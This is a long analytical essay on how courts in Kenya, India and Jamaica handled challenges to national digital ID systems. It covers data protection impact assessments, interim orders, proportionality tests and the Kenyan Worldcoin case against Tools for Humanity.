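In May 2024 Bitok said the government had conducted more than ten data protection impact assessments for the digital ID, according to The Star's *Digital ID plan on course and your data will be safe* (2024). The government does not appear to have published any of them. The number is puzzling because section 31 calls for an assessment of a processing operation. Bitok may have been counting one for each component of the system, successive drafts of a single document, or a set of short checklists.

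Under the sixty-day rule, the ministry should have submitted its impact assessment report by September 2023 for a launch in November. If it had, the obvious reply to Chigiti's order would have been to give him the report. Instead, the ministry got the stay lifted by pointing to a parallel case. This makes it more likely that the ministry did some or all of the assessment after the rollout began. It does not prove that no assessment existed at the time, because lawyers often choose the easier argument and officials may not have wanted hostile experts to examine the report.

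There is even less evidence that the Data Commissioner reviewed the assessments. Mobile ID World's *Kenyan Officials Highlight Data Security Amid Digital ID Rollout* reports that the government said it had collaborated with her office in conducting them, which could mean anything from formal consultation under section 31 to a few meetings. Her office seems not to have published an opinion on Maisha Namba, and if her staff helped write the assessments, they were badly placed to judge them.

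Neither halt therefore led a judge to decide whether an assessment was good enough. Chigiti's stay ended before the question came up, and Mugambi based the August ruling on other grounds, according to press reports.

### The petitions and the cards by late 2026

The court combined the petitions and began hearing them in March 2025. According to Privacy International's *Haki na Sheria v Maisha Namba*, Haki na Sheria wants the court to prohibit the rollout until the system complies with the Constitution and, in particular, stops excluding marginalised communities. Tom Fisher, a senior researcher at Privacy International, was one of the two experts who testified. Privacy International had filed its evidence in June 2024, covering data breaches, how long the state keeps records, and "function creep", the gradual use of data for purposes beyond the original one. The court appears not to have issued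 a final judgment by December 2026, almost three years after the petition.

The government did not wait to issue the cards. Belio Kipsang, Bitok's successor, told lawmakers in June 2026 that it had issued 4.1 million IDs to new applicants over the previous two and a half years, according to The Star's *The Puzzle of 520,000 uncollected IDs as state struggles with sensitisation* (2026). The Maisha card had existed for almost exactly that long, so nearly all of these should be Maisha cards, although Kipsang did not say so. The figure leaves out replacements, which made up 45 percent of the cards in TV47's earlier count. Officials expected to issue about 1.5 million more IDs of all kinds between June and the end of the year. If they did, the total by late 2026 is probably above 5 million.

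The personal number has spread much more slowly. Capital FM reported in 2025 that officials had issued just over 90,000 Maisha numbers in Nairobi and three neighbouring counties. A judgment on the number could still come early enough to change it.

The main delay in getting the card used to be printing and is now collection. Some 520,000 finished IDs were uncollected in government offices in June 2026, up from 460,000 in March. Thiong'o's *Why 600,000 Kenyans risk being locked out of 2027 elections* warns that their owners may be unable to vote in the 2027 general election. Kipsang's department acknowledged that many applicants may not know their card is ready, and promised to send text messages from July.

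If the petitioners win now, the court can order an assessment, strike out particular rules or make the ministry change how it vets applicants. But it can hardly tell 5 million people to hand back their only ID. For the card, at least, a win would have little practical effect, which is the outcome conservatory orders exist to prevent.

### The e-logbook case

A case about car ownership papers raised the same problem in July 2026. On 10 June, Kenya's National Transport and Safety Authority had started replacing the paper logbook, which proves who owns a vehicle, with an electronic certificate. Two petitioners, Javan Onyango and Emmanuel Kiplagat, asked the High Court to suspend the programme, as Kipkemoi (2026) reported in *Bid to halt NTSA e-logbook rollout lands in court*. They said the authority had not shown that it had adequate privacy and security safeguards, and asked the court to make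 it disclose its data protection impact assessments and cybersecurity audits. They also sued the Data Commissioner's office.

On 24 July Justice Patricia Nyaundi Mande declined to certify the application as urgent, noting that the authority was already issuing the documents. She left open the request for a conservatory order. She gave the government five days to respond and set argument for 30 July, and the programme continued in the meantime.

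Either side can argue from the fact that issuance has begun. Onyango and Kiplagat said it made the matter more urgent, because if the rollout kept expanding, a ruling in their case could have no practical effect. But a judge can also reason that the step the claimants wanted to prevent has already happened, so a few more days will change little. If judges reason this way, an agency improves its position by launching quickly. The transport authority held its public sessions from 2 to 4 June, when the launch date was already fixed, so anyone who waited for them to finish had six days to get to court before the first e-logbook came out.

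## How India's Supreme Court restricted Aadhaar without stopping it

India's Supreme Court restricted what officials could demand from people without an Aadhaar number and, for a time, what they could do with the number itself. It never suspended enrolment or made the programme wait for a data protection assessment. Over five years of interim orders, enrolment grew from roughly 400 million people to about 1.1 billion.

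Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues after recording a resident's photograph, fingerprints and irises. To collect a food ration, for example, a holder gives the number and a fingerprint at a shop. The shop's device sends both to UIDAI's central database, which returns a yes or no on whether they match. The government set up UIDAI by executive notification in January 2009, without a statute. The retired judge K. S. Puttaswamy challenged the scheme in 2012, and the Supreme Court later joined other petitions to his, according to the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group.

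### The interim orders of 2013 to 2015

India's Supreme Court made its first interim order in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd) v. Union of India* on 23 September 2013. Two judges directed that "no person should suffer" for lacking an Aadhaar card, even if some authority had made it mandatory. They also told officials to check that voluntary applicants were entitled to a card and not to give one to any illegal immigrant, which implies that enrolment was to continue. Two weeks later the court refused to let the government make the card compulsory for subsidised welfare, according to Bharadwaj's timeline of the case.

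The Supreme Court of India's order of 24 March 2014 arose from a rape investigation in Goa. A High Court had issued an order to help the investigators, and UIDAI appealed. In *Unique Identification Authority of India v. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2014), two Supreme Court judges suspended the High Court's order and barred UIDAI from giving anyone's biometric data to another agency without that person's written consent. They repeated that nobody should lose a service for lack of an Aadhaar number, and told all authorities to change any form that required one. Rediff's *Aadhar card should not be mandatory* (2014) reported that the court was responding to a "plethora of complaints" from people who had lost services.

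A year later, officials were still demanding Aadhaar numbers. On 16 March 2015, the Supreme Court of India declined to examine specific instances of this but said it expected the central and state governments to follow the 2013 order. By then UIDAI had generated more than 750 million numbers, according to The Hindu's *Don't insist on Aadhar, warns SC*.

The petitioners came closest to halting Aadhaar on 11 August 2015, when their counsel, Shyam Divan, asked for an injunction against collecting any more biometrics. He argued that other authorities or companies could obtain the data and exploit it commercially. The Attorney General, Mukul Rohatgi, replied that the court had never restrained collection, that about 90 percent of the population already had cards, and that the government had spent heavily. He also promised that UIDAI would enrol people only with their consent.

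Rohatgi's figure of 90 percent was too high. According to the government's own affidavit, cited in Scroll (2015), UIDAI had issued 804.6 million Aadhaar numbers by 31 March 2015, enough to cover 63 percent of India's roughly 1.28 billion people. UIDAI could hardly have added the 350 million more people needed to reach 90 percent by August. Rohatgi may have meant 90 percent of adults.

The Supreme Court of India did not grant the injunction. It told the government to advertise that the card was not mandatory and repeated that nobody needed one to receive a benefit. It also went further than before by limiting the use of the number to two schemes, one for subsidised grain and kerosene and the other for cooking gas. As worded, the order barred the government from using Aadhaar for pensions or scholarships, even if people volunteered their numbers. The same limit applied to UIDAI's data on individuals,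 except when a court directed their use in a criminal investigation. That exception loosened the 2014 rule on written consent, and Scroll saw no reason for the change.

The two-scheme limit lasted nine weeks. On 15 October 2015, five judges added four more schemes at the government's request: guaranteed rural employment, basic bank accounts, the employees' provident fund, and pensions for old people, widows and disabled people. The order appears in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Adherence of the interim orders of Hon'ble Supreme Court* (2015), a memorandum asking all ministries to comply. The judges thought the additions "would not dilute" the August order, which is hard to accept because the additions tripled the number of permitted schemes and extended Aadhaar from food and fuel to wages, pensions and savings. But the judges also declared Aadhaar "purely voluntary" and said that nobody could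 make it mandatory before the court's final decision in the case.

### Why the petitioners kept returning

In many offices the orders changed little. According to Scroll, officials told applicants that they had received no new instructions from their superiors, or that the computer would not accept a form without an Aadhaar number. To comply, a very large number of offices had to learn of the orders and rewrite their forms and software. Yet the court named no official to oversee this and set no date for a progress report and no penalty for turning people away.

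The petitioners' remedy was a contempt petition, which asks a court to punish someone for disobeying its order. Bhushan (2018), one of the judges who gave the final judgment, lists seven such petitions in the case. The government opposed punishment, and the court left the petitions pending with the main case until it disposed of everything in 2018. The contempt procedure therefore gave no practical help to a person who had lost a pension in 2014, and officials had little reason to fear it.

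Some departments complied while preparing for the restrictions to end. On 19 August 2015, eight days after the two-scheme order, the Finance Ministry told all departments to record any Aadhaar number that a beneficiary volunteered, to keep databases "ready for use in case Hon'ble Court permits its use eventually", according to the Department of Telecommunication's *Linking of Aadhar numbers* (2015). The ministry also told them to pay benefits by other electronic means wherever the court had not allowed Aadhaar. It is debatable whether storing a number counts as using it, but officials went on building the links between databases that the petitioners wanted to prevent.

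### The 2016 Act and the linking deadlines

Parliament gave Aadhaar a basis in statute by passing the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. Section 7 lets the government require an Aadhaar number, or proof of having applied for one, from anyone who claims a subsidy, benefit or service paid for from the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. Ministries then issued many notifications making the number compulsory. The government argued that the interim orders had applied only while Aadhaar rested on executive instructions. The petitioners replied that the October 2015 order lasted until the final decision, and that the government therefore had to ask the court to change it.

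The judges responded inconsistently. In September 2016 two of them suspended an Aadhaar requirement for three scholarship schemes and ordered a ministry to remove it from the national scholarship website, as the dissent in the final judgment records. In June 2017 another bench upheld a new tax provision that invalidated the tax number of anyone eligible for Aadhaar who failed to link the two (Supreme Court of India, 2017). Until the constitutional case was over, however, the bench suspended that penalty for people who had not enrolled in Aadhaar.

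That case had been waiting for the Court to decide whether the Constitution protects privacy. In 2015 Rohatgi had argued, citing decisions from 1954 and 1963, that it might not, and the judges had referred the question to a larger bench. In August 2017 nine judges ruled unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. *Aadhaar After Privacy* (Padmanabhan and Khosla, 2017) describes a "frenetic state effort" after the ruling to link Aadhaar to other identification numbers and welfare programmes.

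On 15 December 2017, Chandrachud, writing for five judges in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) v Union of India*, set out both sides' arguments about the Act but did not decide between them. The judges extended the deadlines for linking Aadhaar to welfare schemes, bank accounts and mobile phones to 31 March 2018, largely on terms the government had offered. The court had called Aadhaar purely voluntary in 2015, but it now agreed that anyone opening a new bank account must still show that they had applied for an Aadhaar number. In March 2018 the court extended the bank and phone deadlines until it gave judgment, but not the deadline for welfare benefits.

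### What the court upheld and struck down in 2018

The Supreme Court of India delivered its final judgment, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, on 26 September 2018, five years and three days after the first interim order. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for a majority of three. Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed with most of the result, and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented.

The majority applied a four-stage proportionality test to the Act. A measure that restricts a right must have a legitimate goal and be a suitable means of reaching it. There must be no less restrictive alternative that would work equally well, and the measure's effect on the people concerned must not be out of proportion to what it achieves.

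Sikri identified the goal as getting welfare to the people entitled to it, through schemes that cost about 3 percent of India's GDP. He thought biometrics were suitable and necessary because a person can hold several ration cards or tax cards, whereas UIDAI's database would detect a second enrolment with the same fingerprints. At the balancing stage, he weighed privacy against the right to food, shelter and employment, both of which he believed protect human dignity. He considered the data collected minimal and the benefit to poor people large.

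This reasoning is weakest on necessity. A fingerprint match shows that the person at the counter is the one who enrolled, but not that she is poor enough to qualify or that the shopkeeper gave her the full ration. If much of the loss came from wrong eligibility lists or short measures, biometrics would not stop it. The government's 2015 evidence also cast doubt on the need for biometrics. According to Scroll, the government's affidavit reported about 1.28 million "bogus" workers on the rural employment rolls of two states, 4 percent of the total. About 809,000 of them had moved away and 274,000 had died, and a clerk could remove those names without using fingerprints.

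The majority applied the test more strictly outside welfare. It struck down the rule linking Aadhaar to bank accounts because the rule covered every customer and froze the accounts of those who did not comply, depriving them of their property. Bhushan would have upheld the rule. The court also struck down the order to link mobile phones, because no law authorised it. It annulled the part of section 57 that let companies use Aadhaar authentication based on a contract with the customer, but upheld the link to tax numbers.

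The court also narrowed the system in smaller ways. UIDAI could keep authentication records for only six months, instead of archiving them for five years. Schools could not demand the number for admission, and children whose parents had enrolled them could leave the scheme when they became adults. The majority also limited section 7 to welfare payments, which excluded pensions that government employees had earned.

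### Authentication failures and exclusion

The petitioners argued that Aadhaar would deny food and other benefits to people entitled to them, because biometric matching sometimes fails. UIDAI claimed 99.76 percent accuracy. The majority replied that shelving the project would hurt the 99.76 percent, and it refused to do so on the basis of "the unproven plea of exclusion of some".

The remaining 0.24 percent of 1.1 billion people is about 2.6 million. The government had delivered rations and pensions on other documents for decades, but in its comparison the majority also assumed that nobody would receive anything without compulsory Aadhaar. The real alternative was to keep biometric checks and require officials to accept another document when a check failed.

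UIDAI's figure of 0.24 percent was in any case a poor guide to conditions in the shops. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17 reported estimated authentication failure rates of 49 percent in Jharkhand and 37 percent in Rajasthan, though not every failed attempt meant a lost ration, since the customer may have succeeded on a second try. Chandrachud cited the survey as proof of serious exclusion. Bhushan accepted that some people had lost benefits, but thought a few cases could not make section 7 unconstitutional. He also held that the section could not be read as allowing officials to refuse a benefit because authentication had failed. This second argument answers the problem better than the first, provided that shopkeepers and clerks know about the ruling.

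The majority called exclusion unproven, which put the burden of proof on petitioners who did not control the authentication records. An impact assessment would have shifted that burden to the government by requiring it to estimate how often authentication would fail, and plan for those failures, before it required fingerprints for rations.

### The dissent and the missing assessment

Chandrachud would have annulled the whole programme. He held that the government had wrongly passed the Act as a money bill, a procedure for tax and spending laws that gives the upper house of Parliament little say. On proportionality, he thought the state had not shown that a less intrusive method would fail to serve its purpose. He also objected that UIDAI ran the system, policed it and handled complaints against it, with no independent regulator above it.

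The judges also disagreed about whether the government had breached the interim orders. The majority held that section 7 had changed the law, so notifications issued under it did not breach the earlier orders. Chandrachud called the notifications "brazen disregard" of the court. He had the stronger argument, because the October 2015 order was to last until the final decision, and passing the Act did not decide the case. The government could easily have applied to vary the order, and the judges could then have weighed the new statute against the unresolved privacy claim.

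His remedy came closer to a suspension than any other judge's in the case. The government would have had to keep the existing data for a year without using it, then destroy it unless Parliament had passed a law meeting the court's principles. Resuming therefore depended on new legislation rather than an impact assessment. The dissent has no legal force in India, but Jamaica's Supreme Court drew on it the following year.

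The absence of a prior assessment did not affect the result. India had no statute requiring a DPIA, and the majority did not ask whether UIDAI had studied the risks before enrolling anyone. NDTV's *Supreme Court rebuts Centre's arguments on privacy infringement* reported that the judges asked repeatedly during the hearings about the status of biometrics collected before the 2016 Act. But they were concerned that no law had authorised the collection.

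Sikri, writing for the majority, upheld section 59 of the Act, which retrospectively validated what the government had done since 2009. He added that people enrolled before the Act could leave the scheme if they refused consent. Chandrachud objected that Parliament cannot create past safeguards by pretending that they existed. In the Huduma card case, Kenya's High Court did the opposite of the Indian majority and used a later statute to impose a duty on earlier data collection.

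### Whether the interim orders protected people or bought the state time

The argument for the orders is that they restricted the uses of Aadhaar with little harm to anyone. Food subsidies continued, and a person turned away by an office could cite a Supreme Court order. Students applying for the three scholarships in 2016 did not need an Aadhaar number. Because the deadlines were extended, customers kept their bank accounts and phone lines until the court struck down both linking rules. If the government had disconnected phones in February 2018, as it had originally planned, many people would have lost service before the ruling that September.

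The case against the interim orders is that they let the government continue the enrolment that petitioners had asked the court to stop, and that enrolment then became an argument for the state. In 2015, Attorney General Rohatgi cited the cards already issued and the money already spent as reasons to refuse an injunction. In 2018, Justice Sikri declined to cancel the enrolments made before the Act because so many people would have had to enrol again.

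An injunction against new enrolment would also have done the least harm in 2013. The court had just said that nobody needed the card, so a pause should have deprived few people of anything. The court could have let people without papers continue to enrol, since Aadhaar gave them an identity. According to the government's affidavit, only 213,800 of the first 804.6 million people enrolled, about one in 3,800, had used the procedure for applicants without documents.

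But delay probably did not decide the case. The majority believed that biometric identification helped the poor, and it might well have upheld a system half the size. Aadhaar could also still have been undone, since Chandrachud described how to do it at full scale, with a year's notice. Delay mainly made it harder to rule against the government. The orders worked reasonably well against particular uses, which an official can switch off by changing a form, but did nothing about the database. Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Review* describes the petitioners' later attempt to reopen the judgment, which they said had ignored relevant facts and arguments. Four of five judges refused in January 2021, with Chandrachud again dissenting.

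### Private use and DPIAs since the judgment

Private companies regained access to Aadhaar within a year. The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act of 2019 removed section 57 but let banks and telephone companies verify customers through Aadhaar if the customers agreed. The court had objected to private use based only on a contract, and the Act gave that use a basis in law. Customers must have other ways to prove their identity, although a bank can make those slower.

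In January 2025 the government widened access again by amending its rules on Aadhaar authentication for "good governance". A private body can now apply to use authentication for purposes such as making services easier to obtain. A hotel chain or an online shop could qualify. The applicant must explain its purpose to the relevant ministry, which forwards the request if it considers the use in the state's interest. UIDAI examines the application before the central government approves it. The rules do not require a DPIA.

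India now has a general law that provides for DPIAs, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It requires them only from a "significant data fiduciary", an organisation that the central government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of its data or the risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe those rights and the purpose of the processing, and assess and manage the risks. Unlike the European and Kenyan provisions, India's does not expressly require the assessment to cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

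Rules published in November 2025 require a designated organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment and an audit every twelve months, and to have the significant findings reported to the Data Protection Board, the new enforcement body. These duties take effect in May 2027. The twelve months run from the designation rather than from the start of a project, so an organisation can launch a system before assessing it. The Board can fine an organisation up to 1.5 billion rupees for failing in these duties.

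The government can avoid the duty by not designating UIDAI or another public body, or by exempting any state agency from the whole Act on grounds that include national security and public order. Even if the government did designate UIDAI, a petitioner would struggle to find a basis in the Act for an order like the Kenyan one. A court could tell UIDAI to complete an overdue annual assessment, but the Act does not require processing to wait for one.

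## How Jamaica's Supreme Court annulled the national ID law

Jamaica's government had not enrolled anyone under its national ID law when the Supreme Court annulled it. The National Identification and Registration Act received the Governor General's assent on 8 December 2017, but the government had not set a date for it to take effect. Three judges heard a challenge in October 2018 and declared the whole Act void on 12 April 2019.

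In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), Chief Justice Bryan Sykes wrote most of the Supreme Court's judgment, and Justices David Batts and Lisa Palmer Hamilton reached the same result in separate opinions. The main question was whether the government could justify the national ID law's limits on constitutional rights, and its evidence fell well short.

### What the Act would have required

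The Act required every citizen, and anyone who had lived legally in Jamaica for at least six months of a year, to apply to enrol in a central database. A new authority would record each person's photograph, fingerprints and eye colour, and adults' signatures. It could also take iris or retina scans and vein patterns. If it could not get these, it could take two of three substitutes: footprints, toe prints and palm prints. The Act excluded DNA. Only the choice of optional biometrics was still undecided, although Biometric Update reported that nobody had yet determined which biometrics the system would use.

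The database would also hold a person's height, home addresses, marital history and existing reference numbers, including those for tax, passports, driving licences and voting. It would record race and religion only for people who volunteered them. Each person would receive a permanent number that could not be given to anyone else.

Anyone who failed to apply committed an offence unless they had a reasonable excuse. Public bodies had to demand the number or card before providing goods or services, and private companies could also demand it.

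### Suing over a law that was not yet in force

The claimant was Julian Robinson, a member of parliament and general secretary of the opposition People's National Party. According to GISWatch, a civil society publication on digital rights, the opposition went to court after failing to win changes to the bill or more time to debate it. Robinson accepted that Jamaica would benefit from a national ID system, an idea that began with his own party under Prime Minister Michael Manley. He objected to particular sections of the Act.

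The Attorney General, Marlene Malahoo-Forte, called parts of the claim "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right", borrowing a phrase from a 1971 judgment. Sykes replied that there is no such test in law. Section 19 of Jamaica's Constitution lets anyone apply to the Supreme Court if they allege that a right "has been, is being or is likely to be contravened" in relation to them. An opposition politician can apply like anyone else, and does not have to wait for the harm to occur.

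Malahoo-Forte also argued that the case was premature because the government was still preparing a data protection law and the regulations under the Act. Sykes distinguished between arguing that a law works unconstitutionally in practice, which requires experience of the law, and arguing that its words are unconstitutional as they stand. Robinson could make only the second argument, which the judges could assess from the text alone. Sykes would not uphold an Act by relying on legislation that Parliament might pass later.

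He was clearly right about compulsory enrolment. The Act itself imposed the duty to enrol and made refusal an offence, and regulations made under an Act cannot cancel its main provisions. The government's argument was stronger on data security, because regulations were to settle matters such as how long the authority kept records of who had checked a person's identity. But if the court had waited for those regulations, the government could have postponed review by leaving them unfinished.

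### Who had to prove what

Under Jamaica's old Bill of Rights, claimants had a heavy burden of proof, which Sykes believed courts had treated as proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2011 Parliament replaced that bill with a Charter that forbids laws that infringe the listed rights unless the infringement is "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". That wording comes largely from Canada, so Sykes adopted the test Canada's Supreme Court set in *R v Oakes* in 1986.

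The claimant must first show that a violation is likely, if necessary from the law's text alone. The state must then justify the law under a four-part proportionality test much like the one in the Aadhaar case, and part of that test is showing that the law harms the right as little as possible. Sykes was stricter about proof than the Indian majority. He wanted cogent evidence from the state, and the claimant would win if the two sides' cases were evenly balanced.

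Sykes held that the government had a duty to put all the relevant information before the court, because it can produce the papers that ministers read before they approve a bill, while a citizen cannot see them and often does not know what to ask for.

An earlier case from Mauritius shows how much the burden of proof can matter. A citizen named Madhewoo challenged a law that required fingerprints for a biometric identity card. The courts there read the constitution as requiring him to prove that the law was not reasonably justifiable. In 2015 he lost on compulsory fingerprinting, although the judges found the rules for storing the data disproportionate. Sykes noted that nothing in the case indicated whether Mauritius's parliament had considered a milder way to enforce enrolment. Because Jamaica's Charter puts the burden of proof on the state, such a gap would count against the state there,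 rather than against the claimant as it did in Mauritius.

Sykes also refused to give Parliament the extra latitude that Canadian judges sometimes allow on social or economic policy. The objection to this strictness is that a judge with hindsight can nearly always think of a gentler measure, as the US Supreme Court has noted when declining to require the least intrusive one. A gentler measure may also work less well, and legislators often have to choose before anyone knows whether it will. Sykes's approach could therefore be too hard on a government that had compared its options carefully and made a debatable choice, but Jamaica's government had not shown that it had compared them.

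### The government's evidence

The government relied on one witness, Jacqueline Lynch Stewart, a senior official in the Prime Minister's office who oversaw the project. She said that many people aged 15 to 18 had left school unable to prove their identities and so struggled to find work. She also cited money laundering, identity theft and Jamaica's international obligations to prevent financial crime. Sykes complained that she gave no figures for any of these problems. During the hearing, Palmer Hamilton observed that the affidavit dealt mainly with commerce and contained little about citizens' rights.

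In the only survey in the evidence, researchers questioned 1,050 Jamaicans at home and abroad in 2013 and 2014. The government concluded in its policy paper that people viewed a national ID favourably and would probably take it up. This worked against the government, because Sykes could not see why people who wanted the card needed the threat of prosecution. He also pointed out that the paper did not explain how the researchers had chosen the 1,050, so the survey was weak evidence for either side.

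Sykes's own reasoning about school leavers was no better documented. He doubted that many lacked proof of identity, because schools had enrolled them for a decade or more and usually asked for immunisation records. But a school may admit a five-year-old on papers that a bank would refuse from an 18-year-old, so Lynch Stewart may well have been describing a real problem. Sykes conceded that she might be right, but her government still had to show how many young people were affected and why a voluntary card would not have helped them.

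### Compulsion, penalties and services

Sykes found that compulsory enrolment was likely to violate several rights at once. He held that compulsory fingerprinting was a search of the person and took away people's control over information about their own bodies. Drawing on Canadian cases, he added that ordering people to go to a particular place to give biometrics restricted their liberty. That last point is weak on its own, since a jury summons does much the same, but at this stage Robinson only had to show that the Act limited a right.

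The government then had to justify the criminal penalty, and it argued that a compulsory scheme needs some means of enforcement. Under the Act, a conviction would not go on the offender's criminal record, and a court could not simply jail someone for failing to pay the fine. But Robinson's lawyer, Michael Hylton, argued that the state could prosecute a person repeatedly for continuing to refuse. Sykes asked, "Are we using a nuclear weapon to kill a mosquito?" He saw no evidence that officials had considered encouragement before choosing prosecution.

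His main objection on access to services was that the Act made no allowance for people who could prove their identity another way. A pensioner with a valid passport might lose money she was legally owed because she had no national ID number. The Act waived this requirement only during public disasters and emergencies, or when health or life was threatened.

Sykes also found unequal treatment, because public bodies had to demand the number from Jamaicans but could accept other documents from short-term visitors. The Attorney General replied that the Act treated all Jamaicans alike, but Sykes thought the proper comparison was between everyone seeking the same service. This is a fair reading of equality but a poor guide to fixing the law, because Parliament could have ended the discrimination by making visitors enrol as well, which would have given the state even more fingerprints.

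### What else the state could do with the data

The Attorney General argued that people already gave the government most of this information when they applied for passports or licences. Sykes answered that no single number had linked those records before. With one, officials could build a profile of a person from separate databases or track where the number was used. He was concerned that the Act made this possible, and he expected governments to use any unrestrained power. He did not accuse the government of planning to do this, but he would not rule it out.

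The Act did set some limits. The authority could release fingerprints and other core biometrics only under a court order or with the person's permission. An organisation that checked someone's identity committed an offence if it used the data for anything else. But a judge who had heard only from the authority could authorise disclosure of identity information to prevent crime or protect national security. The Act also gave outside organisations access to the database to check identities, whereas Aadhaar's rules were meant to limit the response to a yes or no.

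In one passage Sykes wrote that the risk of attack must fall to "no possibility of a successful hack", a standard no system could meet. Taken literally, it would also rule out the tax and passport databases. His sounder argument is that a central store of biometrics needs stronger protection than an ordinary register because nobody can replace leaked fingerprints.

### What the judges took from India

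India's Supreme Court had upheld most of Aadhaar 26 days before the Jamaican hearing began. Sykes adopted the majority's principles for biometric systems, such as consent, limits on purpose and storage, and data security. But he preferred the way the dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, applied them, because he thought the majority had been too relaxed about what a state could learn by combining data. He was free to follow the dissent because Indian rulings do not bind Jamaican courts. Batts also discussed the decision at some length in his opinion.

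The comparison with India also made the Jamaican government's case look weak. Sykes cited Indian evidence that about half of all welfare spending missed its target and that, by another measure, only 15 of every 100 rupees reached the intended recipient. The two figures differ widely, but they gave India's judges evidence to weigh.

He was less accurate about the Indian court's decision. He described Aadhaar as voluntary and wrote that the court had ruled provisions making the number effectively mandatory unconstitutional. In fact, the majority had let the government require it for welfare payments and tax. The mistake made Jamaica's compulsory scheme look more unusual than it was, although India did not require everyone to enrol under threat of criminal penalties.

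### Why the whole Act fell

Robinson's written submissions described the case as a challenge to specific provisions of the Act, not to all of it. Courts can often remove the unlawful parts of a statute and leave the rest in force if it still works, but the judges decided that the rest of this Act did not. Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019) records Sykes's announcement that, with some provisions violating the Charter, "what was left in the NIDS Act could not stand".

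The Act's structure helps to explain this, because the authority could issue a number only to someone whose details were in the database, and a card only to someone who had enrolled. Public bodies would demand one or the other. Without the duty to enrol, the remaining sections would have left no settled way for people to join the system. The judges might have saved a voluntary scheme by changing "shall apply" to "may apply", but that would have been a new policy, with its own questions about access and cost, and writing it was Parliament's job.

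### Justification without an impact assessment

Sykes did not require a privacy or data protection assessment in the test he set for the state, and he did not criticise the state's evidence for lacking one. Jamaica was still preparing its data protection law, so he had no equivalent of section 31 of Kenya's Act to enforce. He came closest to the idea of a prior assessment when he quoted the legal scholar Guy Davidov, who argued that a government should examine a law's effect on rights before passing it, and that if it has not, a lawsuit usefully forces it to do so.

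A good impact assessment would have helped the government by covering much of what Sykes found missing, including the size of the problem and the alternatives. But producing one would not have been enough to win, and if it had shown that a voluntary card would work nearly as well, it would have strengthened Robinson's case.

Kenya's ministry, by contrast, only had to complete the missing assessment before it could resume issuing the same card. In Jamaica, a new Act with the same compulsory terms would have failed again without much better evidence. The ruling gave ministers a strong reason to gather that evidence, but it did not order them to study the risks of the next system they built.

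### The replacement scheme

The government first responded that it was "respectful of the court's ruling" and would review the judgment before saying more, as Greaves reported in *Jamaican government to review Supreme Court ruling on NIDS*. Parliament passed a general Data Protection Act in 2020 and a new ID law, *The National Identification and Registration Act 2021* (2021), the following year. The new law's statement of purpose is much narrower than that of the 2017 Act, which included enrolling all citizens and compiling statistics on their social and economic activities. It covers only the authority, the identification system and "connected matters".

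Enrolment now seems to be voluntary in practice. The Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist* (2026) lists the national ID card among those banks accept, alongside the passport, driver's licence and voter's card. A customer opening a simple account to receive a salary needs any one of these and a taxpayer number.

The rollout has been slow. Prime Minister Andrew Holness showed a proposed card to the House of Representatives in May 2022. The central bank issued guidance on using the card on 17 June 2026, and by July all ten members of the Jamaica Bankers Association accepted it. Several financial institutions had begun connecting to a government platform that lets approved organisations verify people's identities with their consent, and others were to join in phases.

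Holness has since pressed people to register so that they can get disaster relief, arguing that the numbers would prevent fraud and duplicated effort. Gavin Myers, head of the transparency group National Integrity Action, objected that strict ID checks straight after a disaster are generally counterproductive, according to RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief* in late November 2026. Even the annulled Act would have waived the requirement for a number during a public disaster. If the government does make relief depend on registration, people who have lost their homes will have little choice about enrolling, and the court's concern about access to services will apply to the new scheme too.

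### What early review gained and cost

The court acted before enrolment, so it could rule on the Act without disrupting anyone's life. In Kenya, a judge had to consider more than a million people waiting for cards, and in India the state cited hundreds of millions of existing enrolments. Jamaica's government could cite only its plans, and its delay counted against it, since Sykes observed that the country was still functioning more than a year after the supposedly urgent Act had passed.

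One drawback of ruling before the system was in use was that the judges had to predict how it would work from the text of the Act, with no record of failed fingerprint matches or refused pensions. The text was enough to judge the requirement to enrol or face prosecution. It was less reliable for judging security, which would have depended heavily on engineering and on rules that nobody had written.

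About seven years passed between the judgment and the banks' acceptance of the card, but the judgment probably caused only part of that delay. Parliament took about two years to pass a new Act. Some of the later delay may have come from redesigning the system to fit the ruling. The rest probably came from ordinary difficulties with building it, which the 2017 scheme would have faced too. If Lynch Stewart was right about young people without papers, they suffered most of the harm from the delay, although nobody had counted them.

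Early review also depended on the gap the government left between passing the Act and starting the system. That gap gave Robinson time to sue and the judges almost six months after the hearing to write their opinions. Kenya's government began enrolling people eight weeks after its amendment took effect, so a court there would have had to finish the whole case in eight weeks to rule before the system started, as Jamaica's did.

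## How Kenyan courts applied the duty to private technology companies

The ID cases were all against governments. Kenya's High Court has since halted two private ventures for breaking data protection law: Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, and Rology, which connects hospitals with radiologists abroad. Of the Kenyan cases, Worldcoin comes closest to an order against an AI developer, because foreign companies ran it, offered the same product worldwide, and asked people for permission to train AI models on the scans.

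### The regulator's attempts to stop the scanning

Worldcoin scanned people's faces and irises with a device called the Orb to check that each user was human and to tell users apart. Anyone in Kenya who agreed to a scan received 25 digital tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings or US$50. Tools for Humanity ran the project through an American and a German company, and local agents earned commissions for recruiting people in shopping malls.

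Data collection in Kenya began on 31 May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*. The Data Commissioner's office discovered it in March 2022 and asked for an explanation. The companies' lawyers sent the office a DPIA report on 17 June 2022, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). Six days later the office directed Tools for Humanity to restrict processing. It objected that the contracts between the companies were unclear, and that the companies had not shown a lawful basis for the processing or valid consent for sending data abroad.

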